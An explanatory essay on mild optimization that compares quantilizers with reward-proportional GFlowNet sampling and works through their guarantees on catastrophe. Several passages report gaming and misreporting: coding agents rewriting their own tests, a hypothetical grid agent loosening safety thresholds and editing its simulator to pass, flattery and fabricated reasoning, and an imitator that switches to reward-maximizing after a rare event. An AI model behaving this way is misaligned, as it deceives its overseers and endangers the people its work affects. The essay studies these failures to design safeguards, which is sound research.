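# Sampling Plans in Proportion to Reward Compared with Quantilization

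## Why choose plans without maximizing reward

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for the highest-scoring plan. Researchers in AI safety study it because the goals people write down for machines are nearly always somewhat wrong, and a thorough search tends to find the plans for which the error matters most. A mild rule accepts a good plan, usually by drawing one at random from a distribution that favors high scores. One such rule, the quantilizer, draws from the top fraction of a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the things careful humans would do. Another rule samples plans in proportion to reward, so a plan with twice the reward is twice as likely to be drawn, and it needs no trusted distribution. The two rules differ in their guarantees about the worst plans.

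### How the highest score can go to a harmful plan

Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers, which MIRI's *New paper* announced ahead of a 2016 workshop, starts from a system with the task of making money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked.) A *plan* x is one complete course of action, here every order the system will place in a day. The *proxy reward* R(x) is the score the system receives, which may differ from what its designers want. For the trader it is profit. The *hidden cost* c(x) is the harm a plan does that the proxy reward does not register. With both on the same scale, a plan's value to the designers is

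V(x) = R(x) − c(x)

For nearly every plan, c(x) is close to zero. A day of ordinary trading leaves the market much as it was, and among plans for such days, the more profitable one is better. But suppose a tiny share of the possible plans bet heavily on falling prices and then place orders that cause a crash. Such a plan might earn more than any day of ordinary trading could. A system that ranks plans by profit would then put it first and carry it out. This requires neither malice nor incompetence, because the ranking leaves out c(x) and a weaker search would probably have missed the plan.

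The general pattern is Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern made popular. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, lists four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Drafting basketball players on height alone is an example of the regressional kind. Height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest recruits tend to be less skilled than their height suggests. The trading system is an example of the extremal kind, in which optimization leaves the range where the measure tracked the goal and enters one where things behave very differently. This is harder to anticipate because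 behavior in the ordinary range gives little sign of it. Typical plans avoid this problem, which is one reason a distribution of them might be worth having.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. It produces a good answer 49% of the time, a fair one 49% of the time, and a hack 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature that the hack has in abundance, so the answers get rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Weighted by how often the model produces each answer, reward has a correlation of about 0.88 with acceptability, which makes it look like an excellent guide. But a maximizer always picks the hack, which has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability.

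*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that some proxies stay harmless under optimization and that stronger optimization does not always hurt the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out when it does by examining what happens to the true goal as the required proxy value increases. If the goal and the proxy's error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy approaches zero. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not negligibly so, the goal can fall instead. In their example with an exponentially distributed goal, it falls to its minimum because a very high proxy score then almost always comes from a very large error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that, with high probability across a wide range of environments, the true objective first improves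 and then declines as optimization continues.

Language models already show milder forms of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey padded answers, flattery, fabricated reasoning and coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them. Their explanation matches the trading case. Strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

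### From bad plans to catastrophic ones

A designer can tolerate some padded answers. The *catastrophic set* C is the set of plans whose outcome would be unacceptable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most recorded reward hacking falls outside C, and they give an example of how a plan inside it might arise. A utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs a power grid, and rewards it for fewer outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent taking random actions might cause minor problems but would be unlikely to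 cause a catastrophe, because even getting a code change accepted takes real skill.

Marklund and colleagues grant that designers can patch any one failure in a reward after finding it, but many more remain to be found. The researchers prove a lower bound on how much information about human preferences a reward must carry to be safe for an agent capable of fully maximizing it. The bound is d/p, where p is the greatest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and d grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If p is one in a million and d is two bits, the designers must supply at least two million bits. For a realistic coding agent, the paper's rough guess is millions or billions of terabytes. The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, though human preferences are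 surely more regular than that. A second theorem allows outcomes to fall into clusters of equal value, but the bound then stays large only if hitting a given cluster is about as hard as hitting a given outcome. These results do not show that good rewards are impossible, but they are a reason to want protection that works even when the reward is wrong, and a milder way of choosing plans is one candidate.

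### Three rules for picking a plan

Some of these rules need a *trusted distribution* D over plans, under which people believe catastrophe is rare, such as the distribution of careful human traders' plans. Much of the literature calls D the base distribution.

The maximizer picks the plan with the highest proxy reward:

x* = argmax R(x)

A q-quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of D, ranked by proxy reward:

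P(x) = D(x)/q for plans in that top fraction, and 0 for all others

(If the cut falls in the middle of a plan's probability, the quantilizer counts only the part above the cut.)

An unanchored sampler, the plain form of sampling in proportion to reward, picks each plan with a probability equal to its share of the total reward, where no reward is negative:

P(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of R over all plans

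The forum entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design that could readily be built. Reward-proportional sampling has had more practical use. *AlphaSAGE* (2025), for example, uses it to search for trading signals with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to build objects step by step and sample them in proportion to reward.

The *density ratio* of a plan, P(x)/D(x), is the number of times likelier the plan is under the selection rule than under D. The three-answer example shows how much it can vary between rules. Taking the language model's ordinary output as D, the arithmetic gives:

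| Rule | Good answer | Fair answer | Hack | Average acceptability | Density ratio of the hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D itself | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 1 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 | 50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 | 2 |
| Unanchored sampler | 35.6% | 27.6% | 36.8% | 0.63 | 18.4 |

The top tenth of D contains all of the hack's 2% and 8 points of the good answer's 49%, which is why the third row gives the hack 20% and the good answer 80%. Quantilizing helps here only if q is well chosen. At q = 0.01, the top fraction contains only the hack, so the quantilizer behaves exactly like the maximizer. The unanchored sampler's weakness is that its formula doesn't account for how rare the hack is under D. Since the three answers have similar rewards, each gets roughly a third of the probability. Three answers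 are too few to show how this sampler would behave over billions of plans, where the number of plans of each kind starts to matter.

### What a mild rule might promise

People who favor mild rules have hoped for several things from them, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

One hope is that choosing plans without maximizing reward will reduce reward hacking on average. Every mild rule in the table has a higher average acceptability than the maximizer's 0.40, including the unanchored sampler, although that sampler does worse than D alone. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for an agent that trades expected reward against its distance from a harmless starting distribution. If some of the harmless starting policies turn out better than others, then however little information the designers can supply, some proxy and some moderate degree of optimization pressure will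 improve on the starting point. The improvement is in expected value, so the theorem does not limit how bad the rare failures are.

Another reason not to maximize reward is the hope of more varied outputs. Sampling in proportion to reward has an advantage here, since a maximizer that has found one best object need not produce a second. *Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025) explains that proportional sampling preserves every peak of the reward. *GFlowState* (2026), which presents a tool for visualizing GFlowNet training, also says that GFlowNets produce sets of high-reward candidates that cover more of the solution space. However, a method can limit reward hacking without increasing variety. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators by reinforcement learning, limits reward hacking by keeping the generator close to a reference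 model that it updates periodically. That step does not itself promote diversity, so the method also boosts the training signal for images that are both good and unlike the rest.

The most important hope for safety is that the probability of catastrophe has a small upper limit ε, known before the system draws a plan, so that P(C) ≤ ε. The quantilizer and the unanchored sampler most need comparing on this point, because a rule can reduce average hacking and produce varied plans without having any such limit. If the hack in the table were catastrophic and not merely poor, the unanchored sampler would still choose it far less often than the maximizer does and would still spread its choices over all three answers, but it would raise the chance of catastrophe from 2% to almost 37%.

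Variety can work against a limit. A sampler that preserves every peak of the reward also preserves the catastrophic peaks, and a diverse set of plans could consist of a thousand different ways to crash a market. A good average score does not rule out catastrophes either. If the score does not count the catastrophe, a rule that picks an excellent plan 999 times in 1,000 and a catastrophic one the remaining time may have a good average, yet the expected number of catastrophes over ten thousand draws is about ten.

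A selection rule can have a small KL divergence from D and still make some rare outcomes far more likely. The KL divergence, the usual measure of closeness, is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the selection rule, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Because it is an average, a large ratio on a rare outcome can add little to it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if reward has a heavy tail under the base distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. To construct one, take outcomes with a reward above a very high threshold t and raise their total probability to about c/t. Average reward rises by roughly c, while the divergence shrinks as t grows. For example, raising an event's probability from one in a billion under D to one in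 ten thousand gives a density ratio of 100,000 but a KL divergence of only about 0.001 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails, so the theorem describes a possible failure that they did not observe in those models.

Limiting the density ratio for every plan puts a firm limit on the probability of catastrophe. If the rule makes no plan more than k times as likely as D does, then P(C) is at most k times D(C). The q-quantilizer has k = 1/q by construction. MIRI applies this bound to costs of every kind. Choosing at random from the top tenth of D has an expected cost at most ten times that of D, and choosing from the top hundredth, at most a hundred times.

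## The case for quantilizers: a limit inherited from a trusted distribution

Taylor's case for quantilizers is that designers can use what they know about a trusted distribution D to limit harm even when their reward is wrong. For example, they may be unable to list the ways a trading plan could crash a market, yet have good reason to think that careful human traders almost never write such a plan. If D is the distribution of plans those traders write, such plans are rare in D, which limits the chance that a quantilizer will cause a crash.

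### The rule and its limits

A q-quantilizer multiplies the probability of each plan in the top fraction q of D by 1/q and drops every plan below the cut. Plans tied at the cut need a more careful definition. Suppose the plans that score above the cut have a total probability a under D, and the plans that score exactly at it have a total probability s. The quantilizer then picks each tied plan with probability

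P(x) = (D(x)/q) × (q − a)/s

Suppose q is 0.1, 6% of D's probability lies above the cut, and 20% lies exactly at it. Each plan above the cut is then ten times as likely as under D, and together they account for 60% of draws. The tied plans share the other 40% in proportion to D, so each is twice as likely as under D. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Ryan Carey, 2019) instead puts tied plans in an arbitrary order. The limits below hold either way.

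The factor (q − a)/s never exceeds 1, because the plans at or above the cut hold at least q of D's probability. It follows that

P(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every plan x

Summed over C, this cap on the density ratio gives the limit on P(C). Weighted by hidden cost, it gives a limit on expected harm, where E_P and E_D are averages under the quantilizer and under D:

P(C) ≤ D(C)/q

E_P[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q, provided that c(x) ≥ 0 for every plan

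If careful traders would write a market-crashing plan one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer picks one at most one time in ten thousand. The proof doesn't depend on what the reward measures, so the limit would hold even if an enemy of the designers had written the reward. The quantilizer reaches the limit only if every catastrophic plan ranks in the top fraction. When D(C) is as large as q, the limit is 1 and gives no protection.

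The same inequality helps with an old objection to *satisficing*, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. As MIRI explains, a satisficer might build a maximizer to do the job, since that is an excellent way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer could do this too, but the inequality limits how often. If building a maximizer has a one-in-a-million chance under D, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most one time in ten thousand, however well that plan scores.

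### Why no other rule does better on the same information

Suppose designers know only that hidden cost is never negative and that its average under D is small. They want a rule whose expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of D, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. Taylor proved that the q-quantilizer earns the most proxy reward of any rule that meets this requirement.

The proof first shows that the requirement amounts to a cap on the density ratio. If a rule makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as D does, and that plan carries all the hidden cost, then the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times that of D, which breaks the requirement. So no plan's density ratio may exceed 1/q. The rule that earns the most reward under that cap gives the best plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This rule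 is the quantilizer. Any rule with a lower average reward gives some high-scoring plan less probability than the cap allows, so it could improve by moving probability there from a worse plan.

This also explains why a quantilizer has to choose at random. If a system always picks the plan at the 95th percentile, and D gives that plan a probability of one in a billion, its density ratio is a billion, even though this rule may sound milder than drawing from the top 5%. Carey notes that the same problem affects systems that choose the single plan with the best weighted sum of reward and closeness to human demonstrations.

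A small example shows how q trades reward against risk. Suppose D spreads its probability evenly over a billion plans whose rewards run evenly from 0 to 1, and the average hidden cost under D is 0.005. The top fraction q has an average reward of 1 − q/2 and an expected hidden cost of at most 0.005/q, so the quantilizer's guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − 0.005/q

Imitating D (q = 1) guarantees 0.495. The guarantee peaks at 0.90 when q = 0.1, then falls to 0.495 at q = 0.01 and about −4 at q = 0.001. Narrowing the selection from the top tenth to the top thousandth raises average reward by less than 0.05 but risks a loss of 5.

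### When hidden benefits offset hidden harms

The limit on expected cost holds only if c(x) is non-negative, but real plans often have good effects that the reward misses, as well as bad ones. Carey studied this case. In his *robust reward problem*, the part of a plan's value that the designers left out is an implicit reward equal to −c(x), so a plan with a negative hidden cost has a hidden benefit. The system also gets human demonstrations, which serve as D. Carey assumes these are adequate, meaning that their average hidden cost is at most some number h. He reasons that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will show them in the demonstrations. The task is to find the rule with the highest guaranteed value over every pattern of hidden costs that fits this assumption.

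Hidden benefits are a problem because they can cancel hidden harms in D's average. Suppose half the plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half a hidden harm of 1. The average hidden cost under D is then zero, and so is any multiple of it. But if the harmful plans earn the higher rewards, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only harmful plans and has an expected hidden cost of 1.

Carey's Theorem 5, which extends Taylor's guarantee, repairs the limit when no plan has a hidden benefit larger than some number b. Adding b to every plan's hidden cost makes all of them non-negative, so Taylor's inequality applies to the shifted costs. Subtracting b again gives

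E_P[c] ≤ (h + b)/q − b

With h = 0.005, q = 0.1 and no hidden benefits, the expected hidden cost is at most 0.05. If hidden benefits can be as large as 1, the limit rises to 9.05. Quantilizing is still the best choice in this setting, by Theorem 6a. For any other rule that keeps to plans D can produce, an adversary can pile the hidden harm onto the plan with the highest density ratio. That leaves the rule with no more value than a quantilizer with the same cap guarantees. (A rule that also picks plans D never produces has no guarantee at all.)

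So the expected-cost limit requires hidden cost to have a *lower* bound, which is the same as an upper bound on hidden benefit. It doesn't require an upper bound on hidden cost, so a single plan can do unlimited harm, provided that it is rare enough under D to keep the average small. A commenter on Adam Jermyn's forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) mistakenly wrote that the guarantee relies on such an upper bound, and Jermyn doubted that useful bounds of that kind exist.

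Without a limit on hidden benefits, other rules have better guarantees. In the example with a billion plans, the guaranteed values are:

| Hidden cost of a single plan | Imitate D | Quantilize, q = 0.1 | Maximize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative, no upper limit | 0.495 | 0.90 | about −5 million |
| At most 0.3, unlimited hidden benefits | 0.495 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| At most 2, unlimited hidden benefits | 0.495 | −1.05 | −1 |
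| No limit in either direction | 0.495 | none | none |

In the second and third rows, every plan the quantilizer keeps could be as harmful as possible while the plans it excludes have hidden benefits. In the second row, a benefit of only about 0.03 on each excluded plan is enough to offset a harm of 0.3 on every plan in the top tenth. The quantilizer then suffers the same hidden harm as the maximizer and earns less reward. Maximizing has the best guarantee when the possible harm is small, and imitation has the best guarantee when it is large. As printed, Carey's Theorem 8 makes the stronger claim that no rule can exceed the lower of these two guarantees, but its proof only supports the higher one as the limit. That is still enough to show that quantilizing cannot beat both alternatives.

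In the last row, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any other rule picks some plan more often than D does and another less often. An adversary can assign a harm to the first plan and a benefit to the second that cancel out in D's average. As the harm and benefit grow together, the rule's expected value falls without limit.

The limit on the chance of catastrophe holds in every row. It depends only on how often the system picks a plan in C, so hidden benefits elsewhere can't cancel it. The limit on expected harm also holds if designers count only harms, but D's total harm might then be large. MIRI mentions that Taylor's quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If ordinary decisions often lead to great harm and equally great good, a limit of ten times that harm is a poor guarantee, since a quantilizer may keep the harm and lose the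 good. For open-ended tasks with distant consequences, the limit on P(C) is therefore more useful than the one on expected cost.

### Where a trusted distribution could come from

The usefulness of both limits depends on D. The inequality holds for any distribution, but if D gives every describable plan equal probability, nobody has reason to think D(C) is small. Designers need a distribution that they can sample from and for which they can justify a value of D(C) such as one in a million.

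Recorded human plans are the obvious starting point for a trusted distribution, but most tasks have too few of them. Jermyn suggests using a generative model, such as a language model trained on human writing, with a prompt saying that a good person is about to describe how they would carry out the task. The quantilizer would then draw from the model's answers. A writer in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem. Sampling avoids part of that problem because the selection step needs no training.

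Sampling keeps the full protection. Suppose the system draws N plans from D, keeps the best qN and picks one of those at random. The expected number of copies of plan x among the draws is N × D(x), and each copy has at most a 1/(qN) chance of selection, so the density ratio is still at most 1/q. With a thousand draws and q = 0.01, the system picks at random from the best ten. Keeping only the best of N draws caps the ratio at N.

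But these caps apply to the model's distribution, not to that of the people it imitates. Jermyn warns that the prompt might produce someone who isn't good but believes they are. A prompt for an exceptionally capable biologist might produce a technology with terrible side effects, and rarer samples might come from a simulated AI that is only pretending to be a biologist. Testing can rule out common failures of this kind, but rare ones are harder to rule out. If reviewers check n sampled plans and find no catastrophe, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To get P(C) below one in ten thousand at q = 0.01, they would have to check about three million plans and be able to recognize a catastrophic one.

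Predictive models also have a more specific problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that training a model to predict people penalizes it heavily for ruling out things they do, but only lightly for allowing things they never do. Suppose a trader would never place a certain order, and the model gives that order a probability of one in a thousand. This is a nearly perfect prediction of the trader, with a KL divergence of only about 0.001 nats. Yet a 0.01-quantilizer that uses the model as D could place the order one time in ten.

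They also prove a stronger result about an idealized Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of a person and gives more weight to models with shorter programs. Any ordinary model of the person can be modified to behave identically until some unprecedented event and then start maximizing reward. Past data fit both models equally well, so the imitator must give weight to both. If the modification adds 20 bits to the program, the modified model keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. The theorem shows that a system trained by reinforcement learning can stay fairly close to the imitator in KL divergence, wait for a simple unprecedented event, and then earn almost the maximum reward, even if the people being imitated would never behave that way. More data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. The theorem concerns KL penalties, not quantilizers,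 but a quantilizer would also amplify whatever probability the imitator gives to the switch.

The researchers looked for this effect in a language model, Mixtral, which played a teacher talking to a student. They rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies and limited its KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. The 10-nat limit allowed behavior to which the original model gave a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that real teachers go silent even that often. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat version 89% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure in the theorem.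 The experiment is evidence only that a trained system can find and exploit simple behavior that the imitator has failed to rule out.

Their remedy is an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely each action is. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability any of those models gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. As long as the true model stays in the set, the imitator gives no action more probability than the demonstrator would. A quantilizer could use these underestimates as D and ask for help when they add up to less than q. No plan it chose by itself would then be more than 1/q times as likely as under the real human distribution.

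In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator, this imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs. Clients would quit if their restaurant recommendations stopped matching their tastes, and none did. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues list the assumptions that would be hard to meet elsewhere. The true demonstrator has to be among the models under consideration, and the designers have to estimate how much weight it starts with to decide which models count as plausible. They add that nobody yet knows how to approximate the method at the scale of a modern language model. So although a generative model of human plans is a natural candidate for D, predictive accuracy alone isn't enough to make it a trusted one.

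### Whether more useful plans are always more dangerous

Jermyn's more general objection would apply even to a perfect model of human plans. A system that draws one plan from D is about as safe and as capable as a person. Drawing more plans and keeping the best makes the system more capable by moving it toward plans that are rare under D, but the guarantee weakens at the same rate. So he doubts that quantilizing offers much advantage over using the generative model directly.

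The mathematics partly supports him, because the cap applies to successes as well as catastrophes. If one human plan in a million would solve a hard problem in chemistry, a 0.1-quantilizer picks such a plan at most one time in a hundred thousand. For success to be likely, q would have to be around one in a million. The limit on the probability of catastrophe is then a million times D(C), which is useful only if D(C) is far below one in a million.

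This compares only worst cases, however. A quantilizer ranks plans by reward, so if successful plans earn high rewards, their probability rises as far as the cap allows. The probability of catastrophe rises that far only if catastrophic plans also rank near the top. If harm is unrelated to reward, P(C) stays equal to D(C) for every q, and the quantilizer becomes more useful without becoming less safe. The answer therefore depends on how often harmful plans earn high rewards. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a discouraging result from robotics, reports that as a robot's controller chooses from more candidate actions, it increasingly favors those whose predicted scores are too high.

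Taylor proposed escaping the trade-off through what she called *targeted impact*. MIRI describes this as getting a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximization by specifying a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, without requiring low impact overall. Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from, because the condition seemed to lead to exactly the same algorithm. One possible reading is that the algorithm does stay the same and designers apply the limit only to harms in the restricted domain. They would then need a separate reason to accept large effects elsewhere.

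Jermyn also objects to the amount of computing power quantilizers need. Picking from the top thousandth takes about a thousand samples and provides about 10 bits of selection, and he suspects that the computing power would be better spent on a larger or longer-trained model. A commenter replied that designers could avoid repeating the sampling by training a second model on the selected samples. If the training data includes rewards, they could also ask the model directly for plans whose rewards are in the top 5%. Either shortcut replaces the exact cap with a learned approximation. The same commenter argued that Jermyn should have compared quantilizers with systems that search for high-scoring plans without any human model. That seems right to me as a defense of the proposal's purpose, but it doesn't answer his point about capability.

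### Plans with many steps

So far, the system has made a single draw. A system that acts repeatedly can quantilize each step separately or quantilize whole policies, where a policy is a complete rule for responding to whatever happens. Suppose a system picks two numbers between 0 and 1, its reward is their sum, and D is uniform. If it quantilizes each choice with q = 1/8, both numbers are at least 0.875. Only 1/64 of all pairs meet this condition, so each is 64 times as likely as under D. If it quantilizes the pair as a whole, it picks at random from the pairs with a sum of at least 1.5, and each is only 8 times as likely as under D.

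In general, quantilizing each of T steps can multiply the density ratio to

(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = q^−T

Over ten steps at q = 0.1, the probability of a sequence of actions can rise by a factor of up to 10^10. A sequence that careful people would carry out one time in ten billion could become certain, even though they take each action in it a tenth of the time. Taylor gives the example of a system that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. A sequence of individually ordinary trades could therefore write dangerous software.

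Quantilizing each step is safe in the special case where the steps don't affect one another and each does separate harm. The expected harms then add up, and their total is at most 1/q times the expected harm under D. The trading example doesn't fit this case because its harm comes entirely from the combination of steps.

Quantilizing whole policies keeps the ratio at 1/q for any number of steps, but it leaves much less room for improvement. With ten equally selective steps, keeping the total ratio at 10 would mean drawing from the top 79% of actions at each step. With a hundred steps, it would mean drawing from the top 98%, which is hard to distinguish from imitation.

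Vanessa Kosoy's work on finite decision processes (2018), which the forum entry *Quantilization* lists, offers a middle course. In her setting, a system moves among a finite number of states, and each state has a reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. A trusted reference policy takes the place of D. For each policy, Kosoy calculates what share of its time it spends in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The best policy in the worst case is the one that maximizes

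average reward − η × (largest ratio of time spent in any state, compared with the reference policy)

where η is the most hidden penalty that the reference policy could be incurring on average. The reasoning is the same as for a single draw, since an adversary would put the whole penalty on the state that the policy overuses most. The important change is that the ratio now applies to states and not to entire histories, so it need not grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kosoy also shows that such a policy can ignore the past and look only at the current state, if the weight on later steps shrinks at a constant rate. An algorithm can find it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

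This answers the compounding problem when harm depends on the states a system passes through. In the trading example, harm depends on the whole sequence of trades, so each state would have to record every trade so far, and the number of states would become astronomical. Kosoy's algorithm also requires advance knowledge of how actions change the state. Because later steps get less weight, a limit on the weighted time spent in a catastrophic state only weakly limits the chance of reaching it in the distant future. An earlier multi-step version, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), applies to environments where, as Carey notes, the process is ergodic, which roughly means that an agent can always recover from where it has been. This excludes irreversible catastrophes.

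### Setting q from the reliability of the proxy

Taylor's limits hold for any q but don't determine which one to use. Jeremy Gillen (2023) proposed choosing q by measuring how well the proxy predicts true value on ordinary plans. In the simplest version, designers draw plans from D, have people carefully assess their true value, and find that the proxy is off by at most 0.005 on average. They count both overestimates and underestimates as errors, so hidden benefits can't cancel hidden harms. In the example with a billion plans, the best q is then 0.1, as before. If the average error were a hundred times smaller, the best q would be 0.01, so a better proxy justifies a narrower selection.

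Gillen's full proposal replaces the single proxy with a model that gives a range of possible values for each plan. Designers measure how much probability this model gives to the true values on ordinary plans, and Taylor's inequality limits how much worse the model could do on the selected plans. The system then considers every pattern of true values that fits within that limit and chooses the distribution over plans with the highest guaranteed average value. The result is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring plans because the model is too uncertain about them. An ordinary quantilizer always includes those plans, where extremal Goodhart effects are most likely.

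This method is weak because it sets q by average value. Gillen puts all true values between 0 and 1, so a catastrophe that occurs one time in a million under D adds at most a millionth to the average error. A test on a few thousand plans would almost certainly miss it. The measurements could therefore justify q = 0.01 without showing whether the resulting chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand or one in ten. To limit that chance to ε, designers need to set q to at least D(C)/ε, which still requires separate evidence about how rare catastrophes are under D.

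## The case for sampling in proportion to reward

A quantilizer is only as safe as its trusted distribution D, and designers may have trouble getting a good one. The unanchored sampler needs no D, only a non-negative reward and a way to draw each plan x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the total reward of all plans. Drawing plans this way is hard because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word plans, too many for any computer to score. A GFlowNet learns to sample in proportion to reward without listing every plan.

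### How a GFlowNet works

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets and applied them to molecule design. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece. Each partly built object is a *state*, and each action either adds a piece or stops the process. Pieces are never removed, so the process can't return to an earlier state. When it stops, the system receives the reward of the finished object. A route from the empty state to a finished object is a *trajectory*, written τ.

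Suppose a trading plan can contain an order to buy wheat, an order to buy copper, or both. The three finished plans have rewards of 1, 3 and 4. Their sum, Z, is 8, so the plans should come up 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2 of the time. The plan with both orders has two trajectories, since the system can add either order first.

The "flow" in the name comes from a comparison with water in pipes. Picture 8 units of water entering at the empty state and spreading through the network until each finished plan receives as much water as its reward. At every state in between, as much water flows out as flows in. If the plan with both orders gets half its water by each route, then 1 + 2 = 3 units pass through the wheat state and 3 + 2 = 5 through the copper state. The system chooses each action in proportion to the water that flows that way:

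| State | Choices |
|---|---|
| Empty plan | Add wheat 3/8, add copper 5/8 |
| Wheat only | Stop 1/3, add copper 2/3 |
| Copper only | Stop 3/5, add wheat 2/5 |

The probability that it finishes with both orders is 3/8 × 2/3 + 5/8 × 2/5 = 1/2, as it should be. The probabilities of the other two plans are also correct.

The probabilities in the table make up the *forward policy*, P_F. A *backward policy*, P_B, gives the probability of each state that could have come just before the current one. Here, the plan with both orders came from the wheat state or the copper state with a probability of 1/2 each. Multiplying the forward probabilities along a trajectory gives P_F(τ), and multiplying the backward ones gives P_B(τ|x). Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, train the system to satisfy one condition on every complete trajectory:

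Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ|x)

For the trajectory that adds wheat and then copper, the left side is 8 × 3/8 × 2/3 = 2 and the right side is 4 × 1/2 = 2.

The proof that this condition gives the right probabilities is short. Take any finished plan x and add up the condition over all the trajectories that end at x. On the left, the forward probabilities add up to P(x), the total chance of finishing with x. On the right, the backward probabilities add up to 1, because anyone who starts at x and keeps removing pieces must reach the empty state by exactly one of these routes. The sum is therefore

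Z × P(x) = R(x), which means P(x) = R(x)/Z

Since the probabilities of all plans add up to 1, Z must equal the total reward, which nobody has to compute directly. In training, the system builds a plan, receives its reward, and calculates the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the condition. This is zero when the two sides match, and training adjusts Z and the two policies to bring it closer to zero. Earlier methods balanced the flow at one state at a time, so a surprising reward at the end took many updates to affect the first steps, whereas trajectory balance adjusts every step of the route at once.

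The backward policy matters because some plans have many more routes than others. A system that treated each route as a separate plan would give a plan with n routes n times its proper weight. In the example, the plan with both orders would come up 2/3 of the time instead of 1/2. A plan made of ten orders, added in any sequence, has about 3.6 million routes. Bengio and colleagues point out that large molecules would become exponentially more likely than small ones just because they have more routes. Text written from left to right has only one route, so P_B is always 1 and the method is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness.

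The proof assumes that the condition holds exactly on every trajectory, but a trained network satisfies it only approximately. Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, estimates how many training trajectories are enough to bring the probability of every set of plans within ε of its correct value. That number grows with the number of possible states and with 1/ε². For an ε of one in ten thousand, 1/ε² alone is 100 million. In practice, according to *GFlowState*, developers compare a trained network's sampling probabilities with the rewards on a set of reference objects. They also watch for *mode collapse*, in which the network finds one rewarding region and stops exploring. A high correlation on the reference set would be reassuring about typical plans, but it could hide a large error on a few rare ones.

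### The exponent β

GFlowNet designers often raise the reward to a power β before sampling:

P(x) = R(x)^β / (the sum of R^β over all plans)

A plan with twice the reward of another is then 2^β times as likely. The three trading plans show the effect:

| β | Wheat (reward 1) | Copper (reward 3) | Both (reward 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 24.0% | 75.7% |
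| 16 | below 0.0001% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

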